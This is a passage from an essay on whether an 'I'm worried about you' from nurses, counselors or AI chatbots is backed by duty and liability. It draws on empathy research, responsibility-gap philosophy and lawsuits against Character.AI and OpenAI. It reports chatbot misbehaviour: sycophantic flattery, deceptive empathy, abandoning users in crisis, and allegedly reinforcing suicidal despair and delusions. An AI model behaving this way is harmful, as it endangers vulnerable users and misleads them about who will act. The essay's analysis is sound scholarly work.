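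One participant instead took a display of empathy as evidence of a commitment behind it. He was more willing to share personal details with a chatbot that its makers presented as empathic, because he assumed they would prioritize users' security. The equivalent assumption about a doctor is usually correct, because the job carries a duty of confidentiality. A chatbot's sympathetic tone does not guarantee that its provider has accepted any such duty.

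### Testing accountability directly

In experiments reported in "Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence" (2019), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge found that people were reluctant to use automated care even when it performed as well as a doctor. The reluctance disappeared when the AI system only advised a doctor, who made the decision. The researchers attributed the reluctance to people expecting a machine to overlook what is unusual about them. But a doctor who makes the decision is also accountable for it, so the result doesn't show whether people relied on the doctor's judgment or accountability.

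An experiment could separate the effect of who expresses concern from the effect of accountability. Participants would describe a real but not dangerous worry, and all would get the same sympathetic reply, with a promise that someone would call to check on them the next day. A staff member would read every exchange, to keep oversight constant. Researchers would randomly attribute the reply to a person or to an AI system. They would also tell some participants, truthfully, that a named clinic must pay them compensation if nobody calls, and tell others that nobody has to pay. Afterwards they would measure how cared for participants felt, how likely they thought the call was, and whether they arranged other help in the meantime.

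A sample of about 800 people would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations from either the label or the clinic's liability. If a lack of accountability causes the AI penalty, the clinic's promise to pay should remove most of it, and people should value human replies less when nobody is liable. If a lack of feeling causes it, liability should not change the penalty. Liability might also make people expect the call without making them feel more cared for. That result would fit the existing label experiments and still support the descriptive claim, which is about what people expect professionals to do.

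Another group would hear nothing about liability, which is the usual position of patients and chatbot users. If they expected the call as confidently as those given the clinic's promise, they would be assuming that someone guaranteed it without having been told so. The British focus groups suggest that people make this assumption about doctors. If they also make it about chatbots, a notice that the user is talking to AI would not correct it, because the notice doesn't state who, if anyone, has to act.

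## Whether duty without feeling is enough

Premise 4 is that a professional's obligation can protect a patient even if the professional feels no concern. Ordinary practice is a poor test of this because most nurses and counselors have a duty, some training and at least a little concern. The cases below separate these three factors.

| | Felt concern | Training | Enforced duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loving friend | Strong | None | Almost none |
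| Exhausted nurse | None | Full | Yes |
| Crisis-line volunteer | Usually some | Short course | Mostly on the organization |
| Sincere healer with no license | Strong | None that a board recognizes | Little until someone is hurt |

### Four cases

It can be reasonable to rely on a close friend's "I'm worried about you" even though no professional board backs it. Premise 1 doesn't hold between close friends, because someone who has seen a friend turn up in every crisis for fifteen years has a good idea whether the concern is real. In the earlier model, a friend whose own motive outweighs the burden of acting will act even if nobody could penalize a failure. But the friend usually lacks skill, and sometimes the power to do anything.

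Martha Mills died of sepsis in 2021, aged 13, in an English hospital that had admitted her after a fall from her bicycle. Her family had said that she was getting worse, but staff did not respond, and the family had no power to make them. A coroner later ruled that she would probably have survived if the hospital had moved her to intensive care earlier. English hospitals have since introduced Martha's Rule, which lets worried relatives ask for a rapid review by a separate medical team. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services* (2026) reports that more than 2,100 calls have led to changes in treatment, and more than 600 to potentially life-saving transfers. Some of these calls came from patients and staff, who can also use the scheme. According to Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026), every emergency department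 will have the scheme by March 2028. A relative's concern is good evidence that something is wrong, but it protects the patient only if someone at the hospital has to respond.

Friends occasionally have legal duties too. In Farwell v. Keaton (1976), a young man put ice on the head of a friend who had been beaten, drove him around for about two hours, and left him asleep in a car outside his grandparents' house. The friend died three days later. Michigan's highest court held that companions on a night out must help each other if they can do so safely. Most friends who express concern have no such duty.

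An exhausted nurse, ten hours into a night shift, feels nothing for the frightened man in front of her. She tells him she's worried about his breathing, checks his oxygen, calls the doctor and comes back when she said she would. He is as well protected as he would be if she felt concern, and her training and duty give him good reason to rely on her.

It is unclear whether many nurses who don't feel concern still do everything right. *Surface acting*, or showing emotions one doesn't feel, can meet the demands of the job for a while, but *Relationship Between Emotional Labor and Job Performance in Emergency Nurses* warns that it may lead to exhaustion and burnout over time. Most of the 21 studies in *Influence of Burnout on Patient Safety* linked burnout to worse safety. Ryu and Shim (2021), in *The Influence of Burnout on Patient Safety Management Activities of Shift Nurses*, surveyed 301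 Korean nurses and found that those with more burnout reported fewer safety activities. Burnout accounted for about a tenth of the variation in those activities, partly because burned-out nurses got less satisfaction from helping people.

But a nurse who cares intensely also makes mistakes when she is tired, so these studies can't isolate the effect of feeling nothing. Research on emotional labor would be a better test, but *The Level and Outcomes of Emotional Labor in Nurses* found no patient outcomes in the studies it reviewed, though it mentions one study of midwives in which deep acting improved mothers' experience of birth. Because tired nurses make mistakes, how far a patient can rely on a nurse depends partly on the nurse's employer, who decides how long her shifts are.

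A crisis-line volunteer has some training but faces little legal risk. A 1997 federal law protects most American volunteers for nonprofit organizations from liability for ordinary negligence, although it does not protect the organizations. "Comparison of the Effects of Telephone Suicide Prevention Help by Volunteers and Professional Paid Staff" (2016), by Brian Mishara and colleagues, draws on 1,431 calls to American crisis lines that researchers had listened in on and 1,206 calls in Quebec. In the American calls, helpers at volunteer centers assessed suicide risk more often than those at centers with professional staff, showed more empathy and respect, and had better results by the end of the call. In Quebec, volunteers and paid staff did not differ significantly, but both did better once they had more than 140 hours of experience on calls.

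It can therefore be reasonable to rely on someone who isn't personally liable if their training, supervision and motive are strong. The study doesn't show that motive is unnecessary, because people who volunteer for such work presumably care about the callers.

A sincere healer may care about his patients and still do the wrong thing. Hongchi Xiao taught workshops in a therapy that involves slapping the skin, and apparently believed in it. At a 2016 workshop in England, Danielle Carr-Gomm, a 71-year-old diabetic, stopped taking her insulin, and Xiao congratulated her. She became severely ill and died. In 2024 a jury convicted him of gross negligence manslaughter. That offense requires a duty of care, so a person can owe one without holding a license. But nobody had tested Xiao's competence beforehand, and a healer whose competence is untested is unlikely to protect his patients, however willing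 he is to help them.

### The argument that care needs real empathy

These cases support premise 4 where physical protection is concerned. But Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021) argue in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* that some medical care needs empathy that the clinician actually feels. Their argument is aimed at AI, but several of its steps also apply to the exhausted nurse.

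1. Patients do better when they sense that a clinician is empathizing with them as they talk.
2. What helps them is the clinician's attention in the moment, not knowledge of how people generally behave.
3. Such attention requires emotional resonance and a wish to help, which guide the clinician in imagining what this situation is like for this person.
4. AI systems have neither, so they can help patients only by accident.
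5. Simulated empathy misleads patients, because it triggers social responses that make sense only if somebody is there.

They conclude that "empathic AI is impossible, immoral, or both".

For the first step, they cite research on three benefits. Patients drop hints, such as saying anxiously that a headache "just kept coming back", and reveal more only if the doctor seems to grasp why it matters. Patients follow only about half of medical recommendations, but are more likely to follow them if they trust the doctor, and that trust depends largely on whether the doctor seems genuinely worried. Cancer patients who sensed empathy when they heard their diagnosis sought treatment and support more actively.

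The research on hints is the most serious problem for premise 4. If clients open up only to someone who resonates with them, a dutiful but unfeeling counselor may not get a truthful answer about suicide, however carefully she asks.

However, all three benefits depend on what patients perceive. A doctor who is good at surface acting should get the same disclosures as one who feels empathy, unless patients can tell the difference, and according to premise 1 they can't do so reliably. Montemayor and colleagues could reply that convincing displays of empathy usually come from real empathy, and that few people can fake it for years. That is plausible, but it would show only that feeling helps doctors gain patients' trust, not that care requires it in principle.

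They also grant that "the provider of empathy needs no qualitative states", meaning that empathizing need not feel any particular way. Empathy depends instead on the clinician following the patient's emotional shifts. They add that people cannot choose to resonate with someone but can choose to pay attention, and that resonance often follows. A duty to pay attention could therefore produce some of the feeling too, much as deep acting does.

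The fourth step is weaker. A smoke alarm has no wish to help, but it is no accident that it goes off in a fire, because its makers designed and tested it to do that. Montemayor and colleagues describe AI as applying rules to a hypothetical patient, but language models now respond to the details of one person's message, whether or not they have anything like a wish to help.

In *Processed Empathy*, O'Driscoll and Dechant (2026) offer a newer version of the argument, based on biology. They argue that an entity that cannot die or suffer cannot care, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm never gets wet. Even if they are right, mortality is not enough for care, since doctors who are indifferent to their patients are mortal too. They also want developers to be liable when an AI system instigates harm, a remedy that does not require the system to feel anything.

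### Two replies

*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) examines how AI's expressions of empathy affect people, leaving aside whether AI can really empathize. It cites evidence that people often disclose more to a virtual agent than to a person because they worry less about being judged, and that they feel just as good afterward. This counts against the claim that patients reveal themselves only to someone who resonates with them.

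Their other main point is that AI expresses empathy more consistently than people, who tire of empathizing, avoid doing it for strangers and favor their own group. In the researchers' informal tests, ChatGPT did none of these things. They worry that users may come to find ordinary human sympathy cold by comparison, and that unconditional support may encourage harmful behavior. The tests also measured only the consistency of what ChatGPT said, and a chatbot that expresses worry every time protects no one if nobody acts on it.

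Schaich Borg and Read (2024), in *What Is Required for Empathic AI?*, reply that different medical uses need different capacities. A system that answers medical questions has to phrase its answers so that people take them in and feel able to ask again. A care assistant, such as a robot that reminds an older person to take pills, also needs an accurate picture of what that person knows and feels, and sometimes of what they can see and hear. If it guides a disoriented man home, it has to detect whether he has noticed the traffic. Neither system needs feelings, although imitating them may help.

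By contrast, a care provider such as a therapist has to make the patient feel truly cared for. Schaich Borg and Read say that this role requires real feelings, but they take the requirement from other writers and acknowledge that research may show it is unnecessary for some patients. Even for this role, they require the feelings to be causally linked to actions the provider reliably takes for the patient.

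A counselor's work falls on both sides of their distinction. Recognizing that a client is in danger tonight and getting help are closer to the care assistant's job, so premise 4 is well supported there. It is less well supported for months of therapy, where feeling cared for may be part of the treatment. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* objects that requiring AI to feel is a stricter standard than health care usually applies, since medical definitions of empathy generally don't require feeling.

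### Noticing, effort and being cared about

Feeling might still help a professional notice what no rule mentions. In *When Nurses Worry*, Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025) describe a hospital where nurses' worry, rather than an abnormal measurement, prompted nearly a quarter of calls to the rapid response team. *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* found seven studies that reported nurses worrying before vital signs worsened. It lists 37 signs behind such worry, including agitation and a changed look in a patient's eyes.

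"Worry" in this research is partly a feeling but largely recognition. *Nurses' Perceptions of Their Non‐Technical Skills* links it to experience and knowing the patient, and says that novices rely mainly on physical signs. A devoted newcomer may therefore miss something that a bored veteran notices. Professionals also differ in how well they pick up such signs. One argument in *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* is that AI could reduce these differences, even if it lacks the best clinicians' touch.

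Hospitals can get some of this noticing through rules. They can require regular checks, put experienced nurses on every shift, and let nurses call for help because they are worried, even when the measurements look normal. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients* says that a Dutch scoring system based on nurses' worry has helped identify patients at risk. But Byrne and colleagues cite a study in which many nurses did not call for help even though they were worried and knew that the patient met the criteria for calling.

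Software can use nurses' worry without feeling any itself. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes CONCERN, a system that estimates risk from how often and when nurses check on a patient. In a randomized trial, patients whose care teams used it had a 35.6% lower risk of death than patients with usual care, according to Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*. Unexpected transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9%, perhaps because staff acted sooner. The system would have little data to base its estimates on if nurses did not make extra checks on patients they were worried about.

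Feeling can also lead professionals to do more than the minimum, which duty is less likely to do. A counselor meets the standard of care if she does only what her competent colleagues ordinarily do. If she spends her lunch break finding a client an earlier appointment, she does so for her own reasons, which may be professional pride as much as concern.

But feeling distributes effort unfairly. In one experiment in "Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism" (1995), Daniel Batson and colleagues told participants about a seriously ill child on a waiting list and let them move her ahead of children with greater need. Of those encouraged to imagine her feelings, 73% moved her up, compared with 33% of those told to stay objective. A professional has the same duty to patients she dislikes as to those she likes. Duties can raise the minimum level of care and spread it more evenly among patients,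 but they can't guarantee care beyond that minimum.

Being cared about may also be good in itself, even if it doesn't change how the other person acts. In "The Schizophrenia of Modern Ethical Theories" (1976), the philosopher Michael Stocker imagines a hospital patient who is delighted by a friend's visit until he realizes that the friend came only out of duty. The patient is disappointed even though the friend did everything a loving friend would have.

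Patients expect less affection from a nurse, but they may still want to matter to her. Inzlicht and colleagues suggest that people may feel most cared for when someone chooses to make an effort for them in particular, though they call this an open question. Lantos says in *Empathy in the Age of AI* that a doctor who could be moved but chooses detachment is failing, whereas a machine cannot be moved at all. On that view, the exhausted nurse isn't failing, because she didn't choose to stop feeling.

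Duty can't secure this good, because people can't produce feelings on demand, but a hospital can provide something close to it by making one named nurse responsible for each patient. *Care ethics and the transformation of care* distinguishes taking responsibility for a person from taking it for a task, and warns that when many people share responsibility, the patient's need may become nobody's particular concern.

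Premise 4 still holds, because it is only about protective action. But a patient who takes "I'm worried about you" to mean that somebody cares about her is relying on something that no duty backs.

### Whether an unfelt "I'm so sorry" is honest

Montemayor and colleagues follow the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein in treating remarks such as "My head aches" as expressions, like a wince, which nobody checks against the facts. If "I'm so sorry" is an expression of this kind, a nurse who says it and feels nothing isn't making a false report. The remark could still be deceptive, because people can fake expressions, as they can fake a wince.

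J. L. Austin's *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) groups condolences with promises as things people do by speaking. Someone who offers condolences without sympathy is insincere but has still offered them, just as someone who makes a promise without intending to keep it is still bound by it.

Immanuel Kant argued in his *Anthropology* (1798) that people who put on a show of affection or respect deceive nobody, since everyone understands that the show need not be heartfelt. When a nurse tells a family "I'm so sorry", she acknowledges that something terrible has happened and suggests that she will treat it seriously. From her role, the family has a fair idea of what should follow, such as answering their questions and fetching the doctor. The phrase then works as a promise of attention, which she keeps or breaks by what she does next.

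Not every patient shares this understanding. If patients trust doctors because they seem worried, many must take the worry at face value. An unfelt display then misleads them about the doctor's feelings, which is a minor deception if the doctor still acts to protect them and a serious one if she doesn't. The convention also doesn't cover "I couldn't sleep for thinking about you", or an answer to a patient who sincerely asks whether the doctor cares. Sometimes an expression of concern doesn't even comfort the patient. Lantos describes the writer Leslie Jamison, who worked as an actor in medical students' examinations and found the students' shallow expressions of understanding worse than nothing. A professional can avoid the problem by saying something that is true whatever she feels, such as "That sounds frightening, and I'll stay until the scan is done".

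*Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) imagines a robot saying it is sorry about someone's bad day and a person asking, "Do you really feel sorry?" *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* calls an AI reply untruthful if it seems to share an experience. Researchers at Brown University list "deceptive empathy" among the ethical risks of AI counselors.

Many users already discount the feelings a chatbot expresses. Almost all participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* described a chatbot's empathy as "programmed", and people generally value sympathetic replies less once they know that AI wrote them. Schaich Borg and Read point out that other users take a chatbot's manner as evidence of feelings, and that some people with dementia may not understand that it isn't alive. They suggest something like a nutrition label that lists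 the kinds of empathy a system has and lacks. Inzlicht and colleagues consider it dishonest to use empathic AI without telling people what it is.

Montemayor and colleagues don't think telling them is enough. They fear that calling such systems empathic will lower what patients expect of human staff, at a time when health systems want to pay for fewer hours of human care. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) raises a similar worry, that people may come to see empathy as a technical performance.

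Disclosure also doesn't supply the commitment that comes with a professional's expression of concern. A nurse's "I'm so sorry" commits her to something because her role has known duties. For a chatbot, only the provider could make the equivalent commitment. *The Ethics of Humanlikeness in AI Therapy Chatbots* describes chatbots as simulating therapeutic relationships without being able to meet the ethical requirements that come with them. *Why care resists coding* likewise objects mainly to AI that replaces clinicians in dealing with patients, and is more accepting of AI that assists clinicians who remain answerable.

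The convention could extend to a chatbot if its provider committed to doing what the words imply and users had good reason to know of that commitment. Without the commitment, "I can't call anyone for you, but this crisis line can help" is more honest than "I'm worried about you", because the user learns what the system will not do.

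## Who answers when an AI system expresses concern

When a chatbot expresses concern, software produces the words, while a company that takes no part in the conversation decides how the software behaves. In principle, either the system or its provider could back the statement "I'm worried about you".

### Why the system can't be the guarantor

The law places duties only on people and organizations, so nobody can sue a language model. It also has no money to pay an injured user and no license for a board to revoke, so L, the loss from a penalty in the earlier model of enforcement, is zero. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model that gave harmful replies, which may protect later users but does not compensate anyone.

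Legislatures could make AI systems legal persons, as they have done with companies. In 2017 the European Parliament proposed considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. The European Union never adopted the idea, and Idaho and Utah have ruled out legal personhood for AI by statute. In "Of, For, and By the People" (2017), Joanna Bryson and colleagues warned that companies could use such a status to shift their liabilities onto machines that can't pay.

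After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares, and its answer wrongly indicated that he could claim the discount after traveling. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a British Columbia tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800. Since January 2026, a California law has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from defending themselves by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

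### Whether anyone is left to blame

Philosophers have asked whether it is fair to blame the people behind such a system. In "The Responsibility Gap" (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine's behavior only if they can predict and control it. The makers of a machine that learns can do neither completely, so some of the harm it causes cannot fairly be blamed on anyone. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or live with the gap. Robert Sparrow's "Killer Robots" (2007) reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons. It considered blaming the programmer, the commanding officer and the weapon itself, and rejected the last because nobody can punish a machine.

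Later writers have doubted that the gap is inevitable. Deborah Johnson replied in "Technology with No Human Responsibility?" (2015) that whether a gap arises depends on how people assign responsibility, which they can settle in advance. Daniel Tigard points out in "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021) that people hold one another responsible in several ways, some of which still work when ordinary blame doesn't.

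Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci take a middle position in "Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence" (2021). They distinguish gaps in blame, in people's ability to explain what happened, in officials' accountability to the public, and in people's awareness of their duty to prevent harm. Closing one gap can leave another open. For example, a company might compensate a family even though none of its employees can explain why its model produced a particular reply.

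Matthias's argument is strongest for single replies. Developers can't foresee what a chatbot will write to a particular person, but they can foresee roughly what will happen across millions of conversations. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.2 million people out of 800 million. If the system mishandled the conversations of one in a thousand of them, an invented rate, 1,200 people a week would get a bad reply. The company could expect such replies without knowing who would get them, just as a hospital expects some medication errors.

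A guarantor also doesn't have to be at fault. A hospital must usually pay for a nurse's negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong. Helen Nissenbaum's "Accountability in a Computerized Society" (1996) lists obstacles to accountability that have little to do with unpredictable machines. Two of them, both of which law can remedy, are that many people contribute to a program and that software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them.

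### The provider's part in the conversation

*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* calls people's relationships with AI systems "layered" because a third party, the provider, mediates and shapes the interaction. The companion app Replika shows how much a provider can change. In February 2023 its maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play shortly after Italy's data protection authority restricted the app. Many users complained that their companions had turned cold overnight. "Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI" (2024), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, found signs of mourning among users who felt that their companion had become someone else. Luka restored the feature to existing users the next month. In 2025 the Italian authority fined Luka €5 million for breaching data protection law.

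OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o in April 2025, days after release, because it had made the model's replies too flattering. Providers can therefore make expressions of concern warmer, rarer or more likely to come with a referral. This is a good reason to make them the guarantors of those expressions, although they don't have sole control. On Character.AI, users write the characters that other users talk to.

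The provider also decides what role a chatbot is supposed to fill. Earp and colleagues imagine a lonely, depressed user whose chatbot changes the subject and recommends seeking help elsewhere. They consider this response reasonable for a math tutor but inappropriate for a mental health screener. Clinicians have examined a similar reply from an AI counselor.

### Fifteen risks in AI counseling

*How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), the Brown University study that introduced the term "deceptive empathy," compared AI counselors' behavior with professional codes. It used two kinds of session. For the first, seven peer counselors from an online support platform wrote instructions telling language models to use cognitive behavioral therapy, which helps people question unhelpful thoughts. Over 18 months, the counselors acted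 as the clients in 110 sessions, revised the instructions as they went, and discussed the results in 60 group meetings, which a researcher observed.

For the second, the researchers took 27 public transcripts of sessions between clients and human peer counselors. They gave a model the conversation up to one of the client's statements and had it generate the next reply. Three licensed psychologists then independently reviewed these simulated sessions. The researchers labeled the problems both groups raised, and reduced an initial 41 labels to 15 risks under five themes.

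| Theme | Risks |
|---|---|
| Lack of contextual adaptation | Applying one method rigidly; dismissing the client's lived experience |
| Poor therapeutic collaboration | Talking too much; imposing solutions; validating unhealthy beliefs; wrongly suggesting that clients cause their own problems |
| Deceptive empathy | Phrases such as "I understand" that imply a self; posing as a companion to build a bond |
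| Unfair discrimination | Gender bias; cultural bias; religious bias |
| Lack of safety and crisis management | Greater danger for users who can't spot mistakes; poor handling of crises; failing to recognize its own limits; abandoning the client |

The psychologists and peer counselors objected to replies such as "Oh, dear friend. I see you." Iftikhar and colleagues call such phrases necessarily deceptive because there is "no self to reference". This repeats the complaint about missing feelings, which premise 4 sets aside.

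The abandonment risk relates more directly to protective action. When a simulated client wrote of feeling lonely and depressed, the chatbot replied that it was "really sorry" but unable to help, and that the client should talk to a professional or a trusted person. It gave no crisis number. One psychologist said the client needed an immediate resource such as the 988 crisis line, along with a compassionate explanation of the chatbot's limits. Another said the client would ideally have gone directly to a person with more training.

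The reviewers criticized some replies for imitating warmth and others for being cold. These criticisms are compatible if the reviewers wanted replies that helped the client and were honest about who was providing the help.

The study doesn't report how often each problem occurred, or how often human counselors would have made the same mistakes. In the simulated sessions, the client's lines were originally responses to a human, so the reviewers couldn't see how a client would have reacted to the AI's replies. The models, which included GPT-3, GPT-4, Llama 3.2 and Claude 3, are all several generations old. Newer ones may handle crises much better, but that wouldn't affect the study's point about accountability.

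The researchers note that human therapists can lose their licenses or face malpractice claims, while AI counselors are under no comparable oversight. Their example is a Character.AI character called Therapist, which presented itself as a licensed counselor and had been used in more than 40 million conversations. The page carried a small notice to "treat everything it says as fiction". The researchers conclude that chatbots don't fit existing models of liability, but families have since tried to apply those models in court.

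### The lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with Character.AI chatbots. She sued the company, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* lists product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices among her claims. The defendants argued that the chatbot was a service and that the First Amendment protects its output as speech.

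In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. According to Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, the ruling also kept Google and the founders in the case.

A judge deciding such a motion assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway's ruling didn't establish that the app was defective or caused the death. The ruling also doesn't bind other courts. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided Garcia's claims.

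Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety* lists claims of defective design, failure to warn, wrongful death and unfair competition. The complaint, as quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2025), alleges that "a trusted human may have responded with concern" and encouraged Adam to get professional help, but that ChatGPT drew him deeper into despair.

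Seven more suits followed that November. Fortune (2025) reports that they accuse OpenAI of knowingly releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (too ready to agree with and flatter users). The plaintiffs asked a judge to coordinate their cases with the Raines'. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of these eight cases concern deaths, and the people who died were aged 16 to 48.

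In the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy granted coordination and included four later cases. OpenAI had supported coordination, and Matthew Raine had opposed it. The 12 cases became the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August 2026 another judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' case. Both orders concern how the litigation is run, and neither decides whether OpenAI is liable.

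A federal case is proceeding alongside them. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after months of conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his belief that she was plotting against him. Her estate sued in state court and his in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the federal case because of the state one. He refused in April 2026, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged harm to others and whether it encouraged self-harm are separate questions, but he didn't decide either one.

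Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits in October, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, aged 15. The complaint alleges that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, his father said Mathias had been the peacemaker among his friends.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same week. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. The states also cite the models' imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged. The plaintiffs in the coordinated cases similarly allege that mannerisms "calibrated to convey human-like empathy" helped make users dependent, so they treat the display of concern as part of the defect.

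### Claims and defenses

In California, a plaintiff can allege a *design defect* on the grounds that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that its design's risks outweigh its benefits. A *failure to warn* claim concerns dangers that the maker knew or should have known about but didn't disclose. Both can lead to *strict liability*, which, unlike *negligence*, doesn't require the plaintiff to prove that the maker was careless.

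Strict liability normally covers products, not services, so companies have a reason to describe chatbots as services. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically classified software as a service. Conway's approach in *Garcia* avoids choosing one label for the whole app, but it is hard to apply to "I'm worried about you". The sentence resembles speech because it expresses something, but the chatbot's tendency to produce it comes from training, which is part of the design.

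Plaintiffs can avoid this argument by proving negligence. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* compares the verdict to the early cases against tobacco companies. The European Union is settling the question by legislation. Its new product liability directive includes software and medically recognized psychological harm, and is due to cover products placed on the market after December 9, 2026.

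In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI raised most of the defenses that companies are likely to use. It attributed Adam's death at least partly to his misuse of ChatGPT, citing terms that barred minors from using the product without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. Misuse is a weaker defense if the company could have foreseen it, and a company that offers a conversational product to hundreds of millions of people can foresee that some will be minors in distress.

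OpenAI also disputed causation, the point on which the night watchman's widow lost in the arsenic case. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's suicide. OpenAI argued that Adam had shown signs of suicidal thinking long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. But the number of referrals is ambiguous evidence, because it shows both that the safeguards worked many times and that the conversation continued each time.

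OpenAI's 2025 terms told users that they used the service at their own risk and shouldn't treat its output as their only source of truth. They also limited the company's liability to $100 or what the user had paid in the previous year, whichever was more. Courts might not enforce such clauses in these cases. Minors can usually cancel contracts, and in Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California (1963), California's highest court refused to enforce a release from negligence claims that a hospital had made a patient sign, reasoning that hospital care affects the public interest. Lawyers for chatbot users can argue that the same is true of a system people turn to in a crisis, although OpenAI doesn't present ChatGPT as a clinic.

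Finally, OpenAI invoked Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from liability for content that someone else provides, such as harmful advice posted by a forum's users. A chatbot's provider can argue that the output derives from other people's writing and the user's own prompts. The obvious objection is that the model composed the output, not another person. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that the law might not protect AI-generated content, but his remark wasn't a ruling. The defense may be stronger when another user wrote the chatbot's character.

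### The five conditions in December 2026

An AI system, as a holder of the duty, meets none of the five conditions for adequate backing, though its provider partly meets some of them.

The provider can act, though less fully than a hospital. It can change the model, interrupt a conversation or connect the user to a crisis line. It can't examine anyone, and it may not know the user's name or location.

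The provider can easily detect failures that are hard for anyone else to see. A chatbot conversation leaves a full transcript, whereas a counseling session usually leaves only the counselor's notes. The Raines allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. Outsiders may see such records only after a death or a court order. Iftikhar and colleagues also found that people need some clinical knowledge to recognize a bad reply. The attorneys general can investigate without waiting for an injured user to complain.

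The penalty gives a company a financial reason to choose a safer design only if the company expects to pay more in penalties than the design would cost across all users. Suppose the safer design would cost $50 million a year in lost subscriptions, and that without it 100 people a year would suffer serious harm. If each had a 5% chance of winning $5 million, the company would expect to pay $25 million and would save money by keeping the old design. Above a 10% chance, the safer design would cost less. Coordinated cases can raise the chance of winning because families share the cost of documents and expert witnesses. If courts enforced a $100 limit on each claim, however, the company would pay only $10,000 even if all 100 people won.

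That makes the fifth condition, that the duty cannot easily be disclaimed, especially important. California has barred the defense that the AI acted autonomously, but how much of the provider's duty remains could still depend on disputes over terms of service and Section 230.

The stated duty to the user is the weakest point. California's companion chatbot law requires a referral protocol, and ordinary negligence law requires reasonable care, but neither clearly requires a provider to find out how much danger a user is in. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI denies a duty to warn in a case over a shooting at Florida State University. Another plaintiff has tried to apply the medical standard. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT in effect practiced medicine without a license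 when it produced a schedule for reducing a woman's seizure medication.

Most of the lawsuits over suicides and delusions allege that ChatGPT made a user's condition worse. Even if they all succeed, they may do little for someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts and gets sympathy but no help.

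## When an AI company must act on signs of danger

When a counselor tells a client "I'm worried about you", her legal duties determine much of what she must do next. When a chatbot says the same thing, what happens next depends mostly on procedures that the provider has chosen and can change.

### What OpenAI does after a worrying message

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to calm dangerous situations and guide users toward help from other people. It also describes separate software that scans what users write for signs of danger. Trained staff read the conversations this software flags, along with the account's earlier behavior, and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a closer investigation.

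| Step | When OpenAI takes it | Who learns of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis resources in the reply | The user seems distressed or at risk of self-harm | Nobody new |
| Human review | Software flags the conversation or account | OpenAI's reviewers |
| Parental alert | Reviewers see possible acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's | The parents |
| Trusted contact alert | Reviewers see a possible serious risk of self-harm in an adult who has named a contact | The contact |
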